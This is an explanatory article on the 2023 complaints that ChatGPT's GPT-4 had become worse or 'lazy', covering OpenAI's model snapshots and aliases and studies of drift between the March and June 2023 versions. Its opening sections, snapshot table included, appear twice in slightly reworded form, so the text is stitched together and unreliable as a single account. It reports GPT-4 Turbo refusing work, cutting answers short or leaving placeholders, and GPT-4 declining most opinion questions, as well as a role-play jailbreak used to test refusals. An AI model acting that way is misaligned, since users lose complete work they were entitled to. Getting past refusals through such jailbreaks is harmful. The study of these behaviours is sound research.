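# The 2023 complaints that ChatGPT had become lazy, and the measured changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

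## What ChatGPT ran on in 2023 and which parts could change

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Twice during 2023, many users came to believe that it had got worse. In spring and early summer they said that GPT-4, the strongest model available, was getting dumber, and in July researchers at Stanford and Berkeley measured large differences between its March and June versions. From November they said that its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, had become lazy, refusing work, cutting it short, or leaving placeholders where they had asked for finished text or code. OpenAI acknowledged the feedback about laziness and released an update meant to help, but never published a cause.

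Whether "the model" changed depends largely on what counts as the model. ChatGPT in 2023 ran on several layered components, and OpenAI could change most of them separately, at very different speeds and with very different amounts of notice. Outsiders could not see any of this. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are closed models, meaning that people can send them questions but cannot inspect their weights or training records.

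### From weights to an answer

The weights are a very large set of numbers, and OpenAI sets them in two stages of training. In pre-training, the long and expensive stage, the model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training the model's guesses for the next word are mostly random, but after millions of sentences they settle on words like "right", "around" or "back". The software developer Simon Willison (2024) writes in *Training is not the same as chatting* that this stage takes months of work and potentially millions of dollars in electricity. The resulting model can complete sentences, but not in a way that makes for a good conversation.

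Post-training covers the later, cheaper stages of training, which shape how the model responds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it becomes more likely to produce outputs that get higher scores from people, from a reward model (a second model that imitates people's ratings) or from an automatic check. Much of what users experience as the assistant's character comes from post-training, including how long its answers are and how readily it refuses. A company can redo post-training on the same pre-trained base, which is a much quicker way to change a model than starting again.

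Neither stage happens while people chat. Willison explains that a finished model stays the same, sometimes for months or even years, and quotes an engineer at OpenAI's rival Anthropic who describes tens of thousands of servers all loading one identical file. So the weights don't degrade with use, and conversations can't change them directly. OpenAI does use ChatGPT conversations to improve its models unless people opt out, so they may affect a later version, but only through a new set of weights.

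Only OpenAI can replace the weights. It released dated versions of GPT-4 two and a half to five months apart in 2023 and early 2024, but it can switch between finished versions much faster. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to a later model, GPT-4o, within days because the model's answers had become too agreeable, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

ChatGPT puts a system prompt in front of the user's message, and the model responds to both. The system prompt contains hidden instructions, often including the date, that tell the model how to behave and which tools it can call. OpenAI could rewrite it in an afternoon because doing so takes no training. In 2023, users probably wouldn't have heard about a rewrite. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list no changes to the system prompt for that year, though by January 2026 OpenAI was announcing at least some such changes.

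OpenAI announced several new tools for ChatGPT in 2023. It released web browsing in beta in May, withdrew it on 3 July because it sometimes reproduced pages in full, and restored it in late September. A code interpreter, which lets the model run programs, followed in July, then image input in September and image generation in October. Someone who used GPT-4 in ChatGPT that April and again that October was therefore using two different set-ups under the same name. On 20 July, OpenAI also began letting users store custom instructions that apply to every new chat. The model receives the whole conversation so far each time it answers, so a long chat can go differently from a new one even when OpenAI has changed nothing.

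Serving is the hardware, software and settings that run a trained model for millions of people. A provider can store the weights with fewer digits, split the work across chips differently, or cap the length of answers. Some serving changes are meant to go unnoticed. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* reported that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster for API customers, with the weights unchanged. Other changes affect users, sometimes by accident. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI cut the time that one of its newer models spent thinking under two of ChatGPT's settings, and accidentally cut it under a third, which users choose when they want more thought. OpenAI restored that setting on 4 February and explained the episode then. The episode isn't direct evidence about 2023, when GPT-4 had no such setting, but it's a clear case of a service getting worse by mistake under an unchanged name.

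In the last step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers from the same weights on the same day. Suppose a model finishes a certain kind of coding job four times out of five, and a million people each ask it twice. About 40,000 of them will see it fail both times, and some will go online to say that it got worse. In November 2023 OpenAI gave developers a "seed" setting to make outputs repeatable, but promised consistent results only "most of the time".

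### The app and the API

Nearly everything above describes the ChatGPT app, where OpenAI chooses the system prompt, the tools and the exact version of the model. Developers can also send text to OpenAI's models from their own software through the API, where they write the system prompt, pick the model by name and pay by the token.

People often confused the ChatGPT app with the API, partly because OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo as the "ChatGPT API" in March 2023. It later discontinued that name, according to an April 2024 note on OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*. Many of the complaints came from users of the app, while careful measurements nearly always go through the API, where a researcher can fix the version and send the same question hundreds of times. A result from the API carries over to the app only if the app was running the same weights, and even then the system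 prompt and tools differ. OpenAI did not offer an API name that followed the app's current version of GPT-4o until August 2024, when it added chatgpt-4o-latest.

### Snapshots and aliases

An API model name refers to either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a dated, fixed version, such as gpt-4-0613, from 13 June 2023. An alias is an undated name, such as gpt-4, that OpenAI can point to a newer snapshot. A developer who uses the alias in a program gets upgrades automatically, while one who "pins" the snapshot keeps the old version until OpenAI switches it off. In a July 2023 addition to *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), OpenAI promised that for a pinned model "we won't make changes that impact the outputs".

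Five snapshots matter for what follows. The dates below come from OpenAI's announcements and changelog, and from its list of retired models, OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| Snapshot | Released | Alias pointing to it | What OpenAI presented as new | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | 14 March 2023 | gpt-4, until 27 June 2023 | First release of GPT-4 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 13 June 2023 | gpt-4, from 27 June 2023 | Function calling (structured requests to outside software) | 23 October 2026 |
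| gpt-4-1106-preview | 6 November 2023 | None | First GPT-4 Turbo: longer inputs, newer knowledge, lower price | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 25 January 2024 | gpt-4-turbo-preview | More thorough code generation, intended to reduce "laziness" | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 9 April 2024 | gpt-4-turbo | General release of GPT-4 Turbo, with image input | 23 October 2026 |

OpenAI gave two shutdown dates for gpt-4-1106-preview, March and October 2026, and a developer replying to *Deprecation notice* (2026) on the company's forum pointed out that the model had already gone in March. By November 2026, none of the five models was still on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. Outsiders can no longer rerun the 2023 comparisons through the standard API, so the measurements people made at the time are nearly all the evidence there will be.

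Some neighbouring rows differ much more than others. For the change from the March to the June 2023 version, OpenAI said it had fine-tuned the model to recognise when a request called for an outside function and to reply in the right format. That is post-training, although the announcement doesn't rule out other changes. The step to GPT-4 Turbo was much bigger. The training data ended in September 2021 for gpt-4-0613 and in April 2023 for gpt-4-1106-preview, according to a February 2024 copy of OpenAI's *Models* documentation page. The maximum input grew from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000. The price fell to a third for input and to half for output, which OpenAI attributed to having "optimized its performance" without explaining how. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are therefore substantially different products, and a difference in their answers could come from almost any part of the stack.

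The alias gpt-4 never moved to Turbo. It still pointed to gpt-4-0613 in February 2024, and OpenAI retired the two names together in 2026. API customers had to request Turbo by name, and by late January 2024 more than 70% of requests from GPT-4 customers had moved to it, according to OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024). OpenAI almost certainly switched ChatGPT subscribers to Turbo by default. On 6 November 2023, it announced in *Introducing GPTs* that ChatGPT Plus, the paid plan, now had information up to April 2023, which is GPT-4 Turbo's cut-off.

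GPT-3.5, which free users had, went through the same process on its own schedule. The alias gpt-3.5-turbo moved from the March snapshot to the June one on 27 June 2023. OpenAI planned to move it again on 11 December, but cancelled that move and made it in February 2024 instead.

### How silent the updates were

Users' frequent description of a "silent update" is mostly wrong for the API. OpenAI announced each snapshot on the day of release, gave developers two weeks before the gpt-4 alias moved in June, kept the old version available, and returned the exact snapshot name with every answer. In July 2023 it also conceded that while most of its metrics had improved, "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". But the announcements gave little detail. The June notice described the new GPT-4 in a single line, and the January 2024 notice covered laziness in one sentence. Apart from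 the June notice's mention of fine-tuning for function calling, neither described what had changed in training.

Some developers did not believe that the snapshots stayed unchanged. In June 2023 Willison (2023) recorded the official position, from Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI: "The API does not just change without us telling you." That November a developer on OpenAI's forum opened a thread titled *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023), arguing that the company had continued training the June snapshot of GPT-3.5 after its release date. A reply insisted that the models were static and asked for evidence, but nobody in the thread had put a fixed set of questions to the same snapshot in June and again in November. Such a test is easy to run, and a clear difference would have embarrassed OpenAI. I would not call the promise proven, since nobody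 outside the company could check the file itself, but the accusation had little evidence behind it.

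## What ChatGPT ran on in 2023 and which parts could change

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Twice in 2023, many of its users became convinced it had got worse. In spring and early summer they said GPT-4, the strongest model on offer, was getting dumber, and in July researchers at Stanford and Berkeley measured large differences between its March and June versions. From November they said its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, had become lazy, refusing work, cutting it short, or leaving placeholders where people had asked for finished text or code. OpenAI acknowledged the feedback about laziness and released an update meant to help, but it never published a cause.

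Whether "the model" changed depends a lot on what counts as the model. ChatGPT in 2023 had several layered components, and OpenAI could change most of them separately, at very different speeds and with very different amounts of notice. Outsiders could see little of this because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are closed models, meaning that people can send them questions but cannot inspect their weights or training records.

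### From weights to an answer

The weights are a very large set of numbers, and OpenAI sets them in two stages of training. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage, in which the model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training the model's guesses are mostly random, but after millions of sentences it learns to predict words like "right", "around" or "back". The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, says this stage takes months and potentially millions of dollars in electricity. The resulting model can complete sentences but isn't good at conversation.

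Post-training covers the later, cheaper stages that shape how the model responds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning makes an output more likely when it gets a higher score from people, from a reward model (a second model trained to predict people's ratings) or from an automatic check. Much of what users experience as the assistant's character comes from post-training, including how long its answers are and how readily it refuses requests. A company can change a model much faster by redoing post-training on the same pre-trained base than by starting again.

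Neither stage happens while people chat. Willison explains that a finished model stays the same, sometimes for months or even years, and he quotes an engineer at OpenAI's rival Anthropic who describes tens of thousands of servers all loading one identical file. The weights therefore can't wear out or pick up bad habits directly from users. OpenAI can use ChatGPT conversations to improve its models unless people opt out, so conversations may still affect a later version, but only through a new set of weights.

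Only OpenAI can replace the weights. In 2023 and early 2024, it released dated versions of GPT-4 between two and a half and five months apart. Switching between finished versions can be much faster. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to a later model, GPT-4o, within days because its answers had become too agreeable, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

ChatGPT puts a system prompt before the user's message. These hidden instructions, which often include the date, tell the model how to behave and which tools it can call. Rewriting them takes no training, so OpenAI could do it in an afternoon. In 2023, users probably would not have heard about such a change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* contain no entry for that year about a change to the system prompt, whereas by January 2026 OpenAI was announcing at least some of these edits.

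OpenAI announced several new tools during 2023. Web browsing arrived in beta in May. OpenAI withdrew it on 3 July because it sometimes reproduced pages in full, then restored it in late September. A code interpreter, which lets the model run programs, followed in July, then image input in September and image generation in October. Someone who used GPT-4 in ChatGPT in April and again in October was therefore using two rather different set-ups under the same name. On 20 July, OpenAI also began letting users store custom instructions that apply to future chats. Because the model receives the whole conversation so far each time it answers, a long chat can go differently from a fresh one even when OpenAI has changed nothing.

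Serving is the hardware, software and settings that run a trained model for millions of people. A provider can store the weights with fewer digits, split the work across chips differently, or cap the length of answers. Some of these changes are meant to go unnoticed by users. In February 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Changelog* that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster for API customers, with the weights unchanged. Other changes affect users by accident. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time one of its newer models spent thinking under two ChatGPT settings, and accidentally reduced it under a third, which users choose when they want more thought. OpenAI restored that setting on 4 February and explained the episode then. GPT-4 had no such setting in 2023, but the case shows that a service can get worse by mistake while its name stays the same.

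In the last step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. The same weights can therefore give different answers to the same question on the same day. Suppose a model finishes a certain kind of coding job four times out of five, and a million people each ask twice. About 40,000 of them will see it fail both times, and some will say online that it has got worse. In November 2023 OpenAI gave developers a "seed" setting to make outputs repeatable, but said results would be consistent only "most of the time".

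### The app and the API

Much of the above describes the ChatGPT app, where OpenAI chooses the system prompt, the tools and the exact version of the model. Developers who use the API, the interface for sending text to OpenAI's models from their own software, write the system prompt themselves, pick the model by name and pay by the token.

People easily confused the ChatGPT app with the models sold through the API, and OpenAI's naming added to the confusion. From March 2023 it sold access to GPT-3.5 Turbo as the "ChatGPT API", a name it later discontinued, according to an April 2024 note on OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*. The distinction matters because many of the complaints came from users of the app, while careful measurements usually go through the API, where a researcher can fix the version and send the same question hundreds of times. A result from the API applies to the app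 only if the app was running the same weights, and even then the system prompt and tools differ. OpenAI did not offer an API name that followed the app's current version of GPT-4o until August 2024, when it added chatgpt-4o-latest.

### Snapshots and aliases

In OpenAI's API, a snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model, such as gpt-4-0613 from 13 June 2023. An alias is an undated name, such as gpt-4, that OpenAI can point to a newer snapshot. A developer who uses the alias gets upgrades automatically, while one who "pins" the snapshot keeps the old version until OpenAI switches it off. In a July 2023 addition to *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), OpenAI promised developers who pin a model that "we won't make changes that impact the outputs".

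Five snapshots matter for what follows. The dates below come from OpenAI's announcements and changelog, and from its list of retired models, OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| Snapshot | Released | Alias pointing to it | What OpenAI presented as new | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | 14 March 2023 | gpt-4, until 27 June 2023 | First release of GPT-4 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 13 June 2023 | gpt-4, from 27 June 2023 | Function calling (structured requests to outside software) | 23 October 2026 |
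| gpt-4-1106-preview | 6 November 2023 | None | First GPT-4 Turbo: longer inputs, newer knowledge, lower price | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 25 January 2024 | gpt-4-turbo-preview | More thorough code generation, intended to reduce "laziness" | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 9 April 2024 | gpt-4-turbo | General release of GPT-4 Turbo, with image input | 23 October 2026 |

OpenAI gave two shutdown dates for gpt-4-1106-preview, March and October 2026. A developer replying to *Deprecation notice* (2026) on the company's forum pointed out that it had already been shut down in March. By November 2026, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included any of the five models. Outsiders can no longer rerun the 2023 comparisons through the standard API, so the measurements made while the models were available are nearly all the evidence there will be.

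Some neighbouring rows differ much more than others. For the change from the March to the June 2023 version, OpenAI said it had fine-tuned the model to recognise when a request called for an outside function and to reply in the right format. That is post-training, although the announcement doesn't rule out other changes. The step to GPT-4 Turbo was much bigger. The training data of gpt-4-0613 ended in September 2021 and that of gpt-4-1106-preview in April 2023, according to a February 2024 copy of OpenAI's *Models* documentation page. The maximum input grew from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000. The price fell to a third for input and to half for output. OpenAI attributed the lower prices to having "optimized its performance" but didn't explain how. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are therefore substantially different products, and a difference in their answers could come from almost any part of the stack.

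The API alias gpt-4 never moved to GPT-4 Turbo. It still pointed to gpt-4-0613 in February 2024, and OpenAI retired both names together in 2026. API customers who wanted the new model had to request it by name. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) reports that more than 70% of requests from GPT-4 API customers had moved to Turbo by late January 2024. ChatGPT subscribers got the new model by default. OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs*, published on 6 November 2023, announced that ChatGPT Plus, the paid plan, now had information up to April 2023. That is GPT-4 Turbo's cut-off, so the app had almost certainly changed models.

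GPT-3.5, which free users had, went through the same process on its own schedule. OpenAI moved the alias gpt-3.5-turbo from the March snapshot to the June one on 27 June 2023. It planned to move the alias again on 11 December, but postponed the move to February 2024 and chose a newer snapshot for it.

### How silent the updates were

OpenAI mostly did not change the API silently, though users often called what they believed had happened a "silent update". It announced each snapshot on the day of release, gave developers two weeks before the gpt-4 alias moved in June, kept the old version available, and returned the exact snapshot name with every answer. In July 2023 it also conceded that while most of its metrics had improved, "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". But the announcements contained little detail. The June notice had one line specifically about the new GPT-4,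 and the January 2024 notice had one sentence about laziness. Neither described how the training had changed beyond the work on function calling.

Some developers did not believe that the snapshots stayed fixed. In June 2023 Willison (2023) recorded the official position, from Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI: "The API does not just change without us telling you." That November a developer on OpenAI's forum opened a thread titled *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023), arguing that the company had kept training the June snapshot of GPT-3.5 after its release date. Someone replied that the models were static and asked for evidence. Nobody in the thread supplied any, such as a comparison of the same snapshot's answers to a fixed set of questions in June and November, which would have been easy to run. OpenAI's promise remains unproven because no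 outsider could check the model file, but little evidence supported the accusation.

Through the winter of 2022–23 OpenAI logged changes to ChatGPT's model in its release notes, and for a while it showed a version label at the bottom of the screen. GPT-4 arrived on 14 March 2023. OpenAI then logged no change to the app's GPT-4 model until GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024, though it released four more snapshots through the API in those fourteen months. It almost certainly replaced the app's March weights during that time without logging it, because the app's knowledge jumped on 6 November 2023. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often it did so. Willison suspected in June 2023 that the app got new versions a lot more frequently than the API did, and someone replying in the forum thread conceded that ChatGPT changes over time and can get worse at things a user cares about. OpenAI's dedicated log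 of model changes begins only in July 2024. When it announced an update to GPT-4o that August, OpenAI wrote that working out how to measure and describe such changes was still a matter of research.

### Behaviour, capability and drift

Suppose a user asks for a program that needs 200 lines of code. One version of a model writes all 200, but a later version writes 30 and adds a comment telling the user to fill in the rest. The model's behaviour, meaning what it does when given a particular prompt, has changed. If the user then insists on every line and the later version produces 200 lines that work, its capability, meaning what it can do under the best prompting, is intact for this task. If no wording ever produced the full program, one would start to suspect that the model had lost the ability.

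A model's behaviour is easier to establish than its capability. Running a prompt once shows how the model responds to it, give or take the randomness of sampling. But nobody can try every prompt, so while one success shows that the model has an ability, any number of failures may only mean that people haven't found the right wording. Changes in behaviour still matter, because most people type an ordinary request and take what comes back, and a business may have built software that relies on answers in a certain form. OpenAI now warns, in *What to expect when models change*, that even subtle differences in how a model responds may affect people's workflows.

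Drift is a change over time in the behaviour of a service that keeps the same name. The gpt-4 alias drifted on 27 June 2023 if the snapshots it pointed to before and after that date behaved differently, even though each snapshot stayed fixed. ChatGPT could drift through a change to any of its layers, and although these changes look alike to users, they differ in what users lose. An edit to the system prompt can make answers shorter without changing the weights or their capabilities. New post-training, or storing the weights with fewer digits, can change both behaviour and capability.

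## The study that found GPT-4 doing worse in June than in March 2023

The best evidence that GPT-4 got worse during 2023 is a July study from Stanford and Berkeley, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, when guessing would score about 50%. Some enthusiasts who already believed GPT-4 had become less useful took the study as proof, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

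Chen and colleagues revised the paper that October, and the figures below come from the revised version. Harvard Data Science Review had published the study by March 2024 (Price, 2024, *Journal Article*). Press reports from the first weeks give a much steeper fall on the prime test, from 97.6% to 2.4%, because the first version of that test contained only primes.

### How the comparison worked

Chen and colleagues used the API to test the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They sent each question as a user message, kept the default system prompt and set the temperature to 0.1. Temperature controls the randomness in picking each token, and OpenAI's default is 1. At 0.1, the software takes the most probable token nearly every time, so less of the difference between two versions comes from chance.

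The study used eight tasks that researchers often use to test language models and that are fairly easy to mark, each with one main score. For the maths questions and the medical exam, the score was accuracy. For sensitive questions and opinion polls, it was the share that the model answered directly. For code, it was the share of programs that ran and passed their tests exactly as the model delivered them.

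They also measured the length of answers in characters and what they call mismatch, the share of questions on which the two versions gave different final answers. Mismatch can show changes that accuracy doesn't. If a new version corrects ten old mistakes and makes ten new ones, its accuracy stays the same, but all twenty changes are included in the mismatch.

| Task | What the score counts | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
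|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000 numbers) | Correct answers | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500 questions) | Correct answers | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Questions answered directly | 21.0% to 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Opinion polls (1,506 questions) | Questions answered directly | 97.6% to 22.1% | Up 2 points, nearly all answered in both |
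| Multi-hop questions, which need facts from several sources | Exact matches with the right answer | 1.2% to 37.8% | Down almost 9 points |
| Writing code (50 easy problems) | Programs that passed as delivered | 52.0% to 10.0% | 22.0% to 2.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% to 82.4% | Down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact matches with the right answer | Up about 2 points, to 27.4% | Up about 2 points, to 12.2% |

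GPT-4's score fell on six of the eight tasks. One of those falls is arguably an improvement, since the model was not supposed to answer the sensitive questions. GPT-3.5's scores rose on both maths tasks. Chen and colleagues say they were trying only to show that large drift exists on simple tasks, not to assess ChatGPT as a whole. Averaging the scores would therefore not show how much worse GPT-4 had become for a typical user.

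Complaints about GPT-4 in the app began in the spring, before the June snapshot came out. The comparison supports those early complaints only if the app was already running something close to the June weights, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it was.

### What changed in the answers

The prime-number test used chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A typical question was whether 17077 is prime, followed by an instruction to think step by step and then answer "[Yes]" or "[No]". The March version of GPT-4 checked whether the number was even, found its square root, tried dividing it by the primes below that, and correctly answered yes. The June version wrote no steps and answered no. Across the whole test, GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June.

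To see how much the missing steps mattered, Chen and colleagues asked the same questions without the instruction to think step by step. The March version's accuracy dropped to 59.6%, while the June version's stayed at 51.0%. The gap between the versions was 8.6 points without the instruction and 32.9 points with it. About three-quarters of the larger gap arose because the instruction no longer helped the June version, though it had helped the March version a great deal. The June version scored 51% because it called nearly 99% of the numbers composite and half of them were.

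GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions for a related reason. In March it tended to write "[No]" before its reasoning, so it sometimes gave the wrong answer and then correctly worked out that the number was prime. In June it put the reasoning first.

The second maths task was to count the happy numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if adding up the squares of its digits, and repeating this on each result, eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. Counting them takes many small sums, and GPT-4's average answer in March was about 2,160 characters long. In June it was 10 characters, and the model usually just said that there was one happy number. Without the instruction to work step by step, the June version's accuracy was slightly higher than the March version's, at 32.0% against 27.0%, so the whole fall on this task came from the missing steps.

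On other tasks, GPT-4 became more cautious and briefer. In March it answered nearly every opinion question, but in June it declined more than three-quarters of them, for instance by saying that as an AI it had no personal opinions. Its average reply to sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it stopped explaining its refusals. Chen and colleagues also put the sensitive questions inside a popular jailbreak, a prompt that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot with no restrictions. GPT-4 then answered directly 78% of the time in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 did so almost every time in both months.

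The scores for code and for multi-hop questions depended heavily on formatting. In June GPT-4 put extra marks around its programs, so the automatic judge could not run them. With non-code text removed, its pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The multi-hop test used LangChain, a software framework that lets a model search Wikipedia in several rounds and expects each reply in a fixed format. In the example Chen and colleagues print, the March version of GPT-4 found the right answer, but LangChain could not read its reply and returned an error. A score as low as 1.2% probably reflects how well the model fit the framework more than what GPT-4 could look up.

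On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. At most about 8% of its answers went from right to wrong, and at most 4% went from wrong to right. Someone who relied on particular answers would have noticed more change than they would expect from the drop in accuracy.

### The instruction-following hypothesis

Chen and colleagues proposed that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which would explain several of these changes. The June version skipped the reasoning steps that the maths prompts asked for, declined to pick an option when the opinion prompt told it to, and added formatting marks and comments when the coding prompt asked for code only.

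Ordinary benchmarks can't test this idea well because they mix following instructions with knowledge and reasoning, so Chen and colleagues wrote instructions that take little skill to carry out. One set asked questions about 200 research abstracts and required a yes-or-no answer in square brackets. GPT-4 followed this instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. Another told the model not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" in reply to sensitive questions. GPT-4 complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. The June version also did worse when asked to describe something in words ending in a certain letter, or to put brackets around the first letter of every word.

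The fall from 99.5% to 0.5%, or from 199 successes in 200 questions to one, seems to come almost entirely from a change in capitalisation. The June version put its answer in square brackets as asked, but it capitalised the first letter, and the scoring counted that as a failure. The prime-number prompt in the same paper asked for a capitalised "[Yes]" or "[No]", so the June version would have passed there. The change would still have broken a program that looked for a lowercase "yes", but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 had generally stopped following instructions.

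Chen and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to edit the first sentences of papers by adding a comma to each word, removing quotation marks or capitalising letters. Given one of these instructions at a time, the March and June versions performed about equally, with changes between −2 and +4 points. Given two at once, the June version was less accurate, by 24 points for commas combined with removing quotation marks and by 9.2 points for commas combined with capitals. One typical mistake was to put a comma after every character.

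These results only partly support the claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-4's ability to follow instructions had decreased. The June version followed some instructions less often, especially in combination, and it often ignored "think step by step". It handled other simple instructions as well as before, and it followed LangChain's required format far better than the March version had. That improvement fits OpenAI's statement that it had tuned the June model to reply in set formats for function calls, though Chen and colleagues did not test the connection.

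Changes in instruction following also don't explain most of GPT-3.5's drift. Chen and colleagues found no consistent change in how well it followed instructions, yet its answers changed a great deal.

### How much of the difference was noise

Chen and colleagues repeated some runs of the opinion polls to see how much of the difference came from random sampling. When they ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, its answers differed on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% of the answers changed, about four times the larger of those figures.

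The study's repeat runs are a null test, since they compare two samples from the same unchanged model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a paper on measuring drift, calls them the closest published counterpart to its own null test. They cover only one task and one model. This hardly matters for GPT-4's biggest changes, since no plausible amount of noise would take a response rate from 97.6% to 22.1%. It matters more for the medical exam, where 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed. If GPT-4 disagreed with itself there as often as the June version of GPT-3.5 did on opinions, more than half of those changes would be noise. Whether it did is unknown, because the study reports no repeat run of GPT-4 on the exam.

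Studies of radiology exams show how easily random variation can be mistaken for a change in the model. Payne, Purohit and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of GPT-4 on the American College of Radiology In-training Examination*, gave GPT-4 the same exam twice, several months apart. It changed 25.5% of its answers, but its accuracy stayed the same. *Evaluation of Reliability, Repeatability, Robustness, and Confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* (2024) describes a similar test in which the models answered 150 questions three times, with at least a month between the first two attempts and a week between the last two. GPT-4 got 121, 117 and 115 right, a decline too small to distinguish from chance, but it gave the same answer all three times on only 76.7% of the questions. GPT-3.5 did so on 61.3%.

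### Other measurements of the same models

Tu, Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2023) tracked GPT-3.5 much more closely in *ChatLog* than Chen and colleagues did. From March 2023, they sent the gpt-3.5-turbo alias nearly 39,000 benchmark questions every month and 1,000 open-ended questions three times a day.

Tu and colleagues tracked 20 tasks for seven months, and only 10 of the 120 month-to-month comparisons showed a change of more than a tenth of the earlier score. The worst case was SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage of text, where GPT-3.5's score fell from 58.1 in March to 48.2 in April and 43.8 in September. On 16 of the 20 tasks the September score was lower than the March one, usually by less than 5 points, although Tu and colleagues say in their abstract that most of ChatGPT's capabilities improved over time. This looks like a slight decline, without the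 dramatic swings that Chen and colleagues found.

Part of the explanation is that the two groups used different tasks. Many of ChatLog's tasks need only a short label, such as whether a message is spam, so a model's score drops little if it stops writing out its reasoning. The maths results also depended on the test. Chen and colleagues found the June version of GPT-3.5 far better than the March version on questions about primes and happy numbers, but in ChatLog, GPT-3.5's score on school-level word problems fell from 78.0% in June to 73.4% in July, after the alias had moved to the June version.

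Because Tu and colleagues asked questions daily, they could see when changes happened. They scored each answer by how many of its words also appeared in a human-written reference answer. The average score stayed nearly flat for weeks, then jumped on 24 March and again on 28 June. To check whether these jumps were real, they divided the difference between two periods by the difference that chance would normally produce. A result above 2.58 or below −2.58 would be rare if nothing had changed. The result was 17 for the March jump and −142 for the June one, while comparisons within the stable periods gave about −1 and 0.2.

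The June jump came the day after OpenAI moved the gpt-3.5-turbo alias. The March jump is harder to explain. Tu and colleagues took it for a new version, but its date doesn't match any alias move that OpenAI announced. The API model may have changed without notice, although a change in how the model was served or how the group collected its data might have produced the same result. The March jump was also much smaller than the June one. It is some evidence against OpenAI's assurance that it did not change the API silently, but one unexplained jump doesn't show that the assurance was false.

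The largest independent comparison of the two GPT-4 versions comes from the votes of ordinary users. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The research group LMSYS, which runs the site, uses these votes to calculate ratings like those of chess players. In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave the March version of GPT-4 a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152. Under the usual chess formula, the higher-rated player's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in ratings. The 49-point difference therefore means that users would prefer the March version's answer about 57% of the time.

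LMSYS was cautious about this result because it had dropped the March version of GPT-4 after the June change. The two versions had therefore collected votes in different months, from different people and against different rivals, which could distort the ratings. LMSYS then put the March version back on the site, and it was still doing well after about 1,000 new votes, which makes a real preference for it more likely. The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 had nearly equal ratings, 1106 and 1112.

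Radiologists found that both models' accuracy moved in the same direction as on the maths tasks. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Accuracy and Drift in Radiology Diagnosis Please Cases*, gave the snapshots written descriptions of 287 published cases and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 5.92 percentage points and GPT-3.5's rose by 2.79, according to *ChatGPT-4 shows improvement over GPT-3.5 in text-based imaging cases*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. These changes, equal to 17 fewer correct cases for GPT-4 and 8 more for GPT-3.5, are modest, but the task is much closer to real work than spotting primes.

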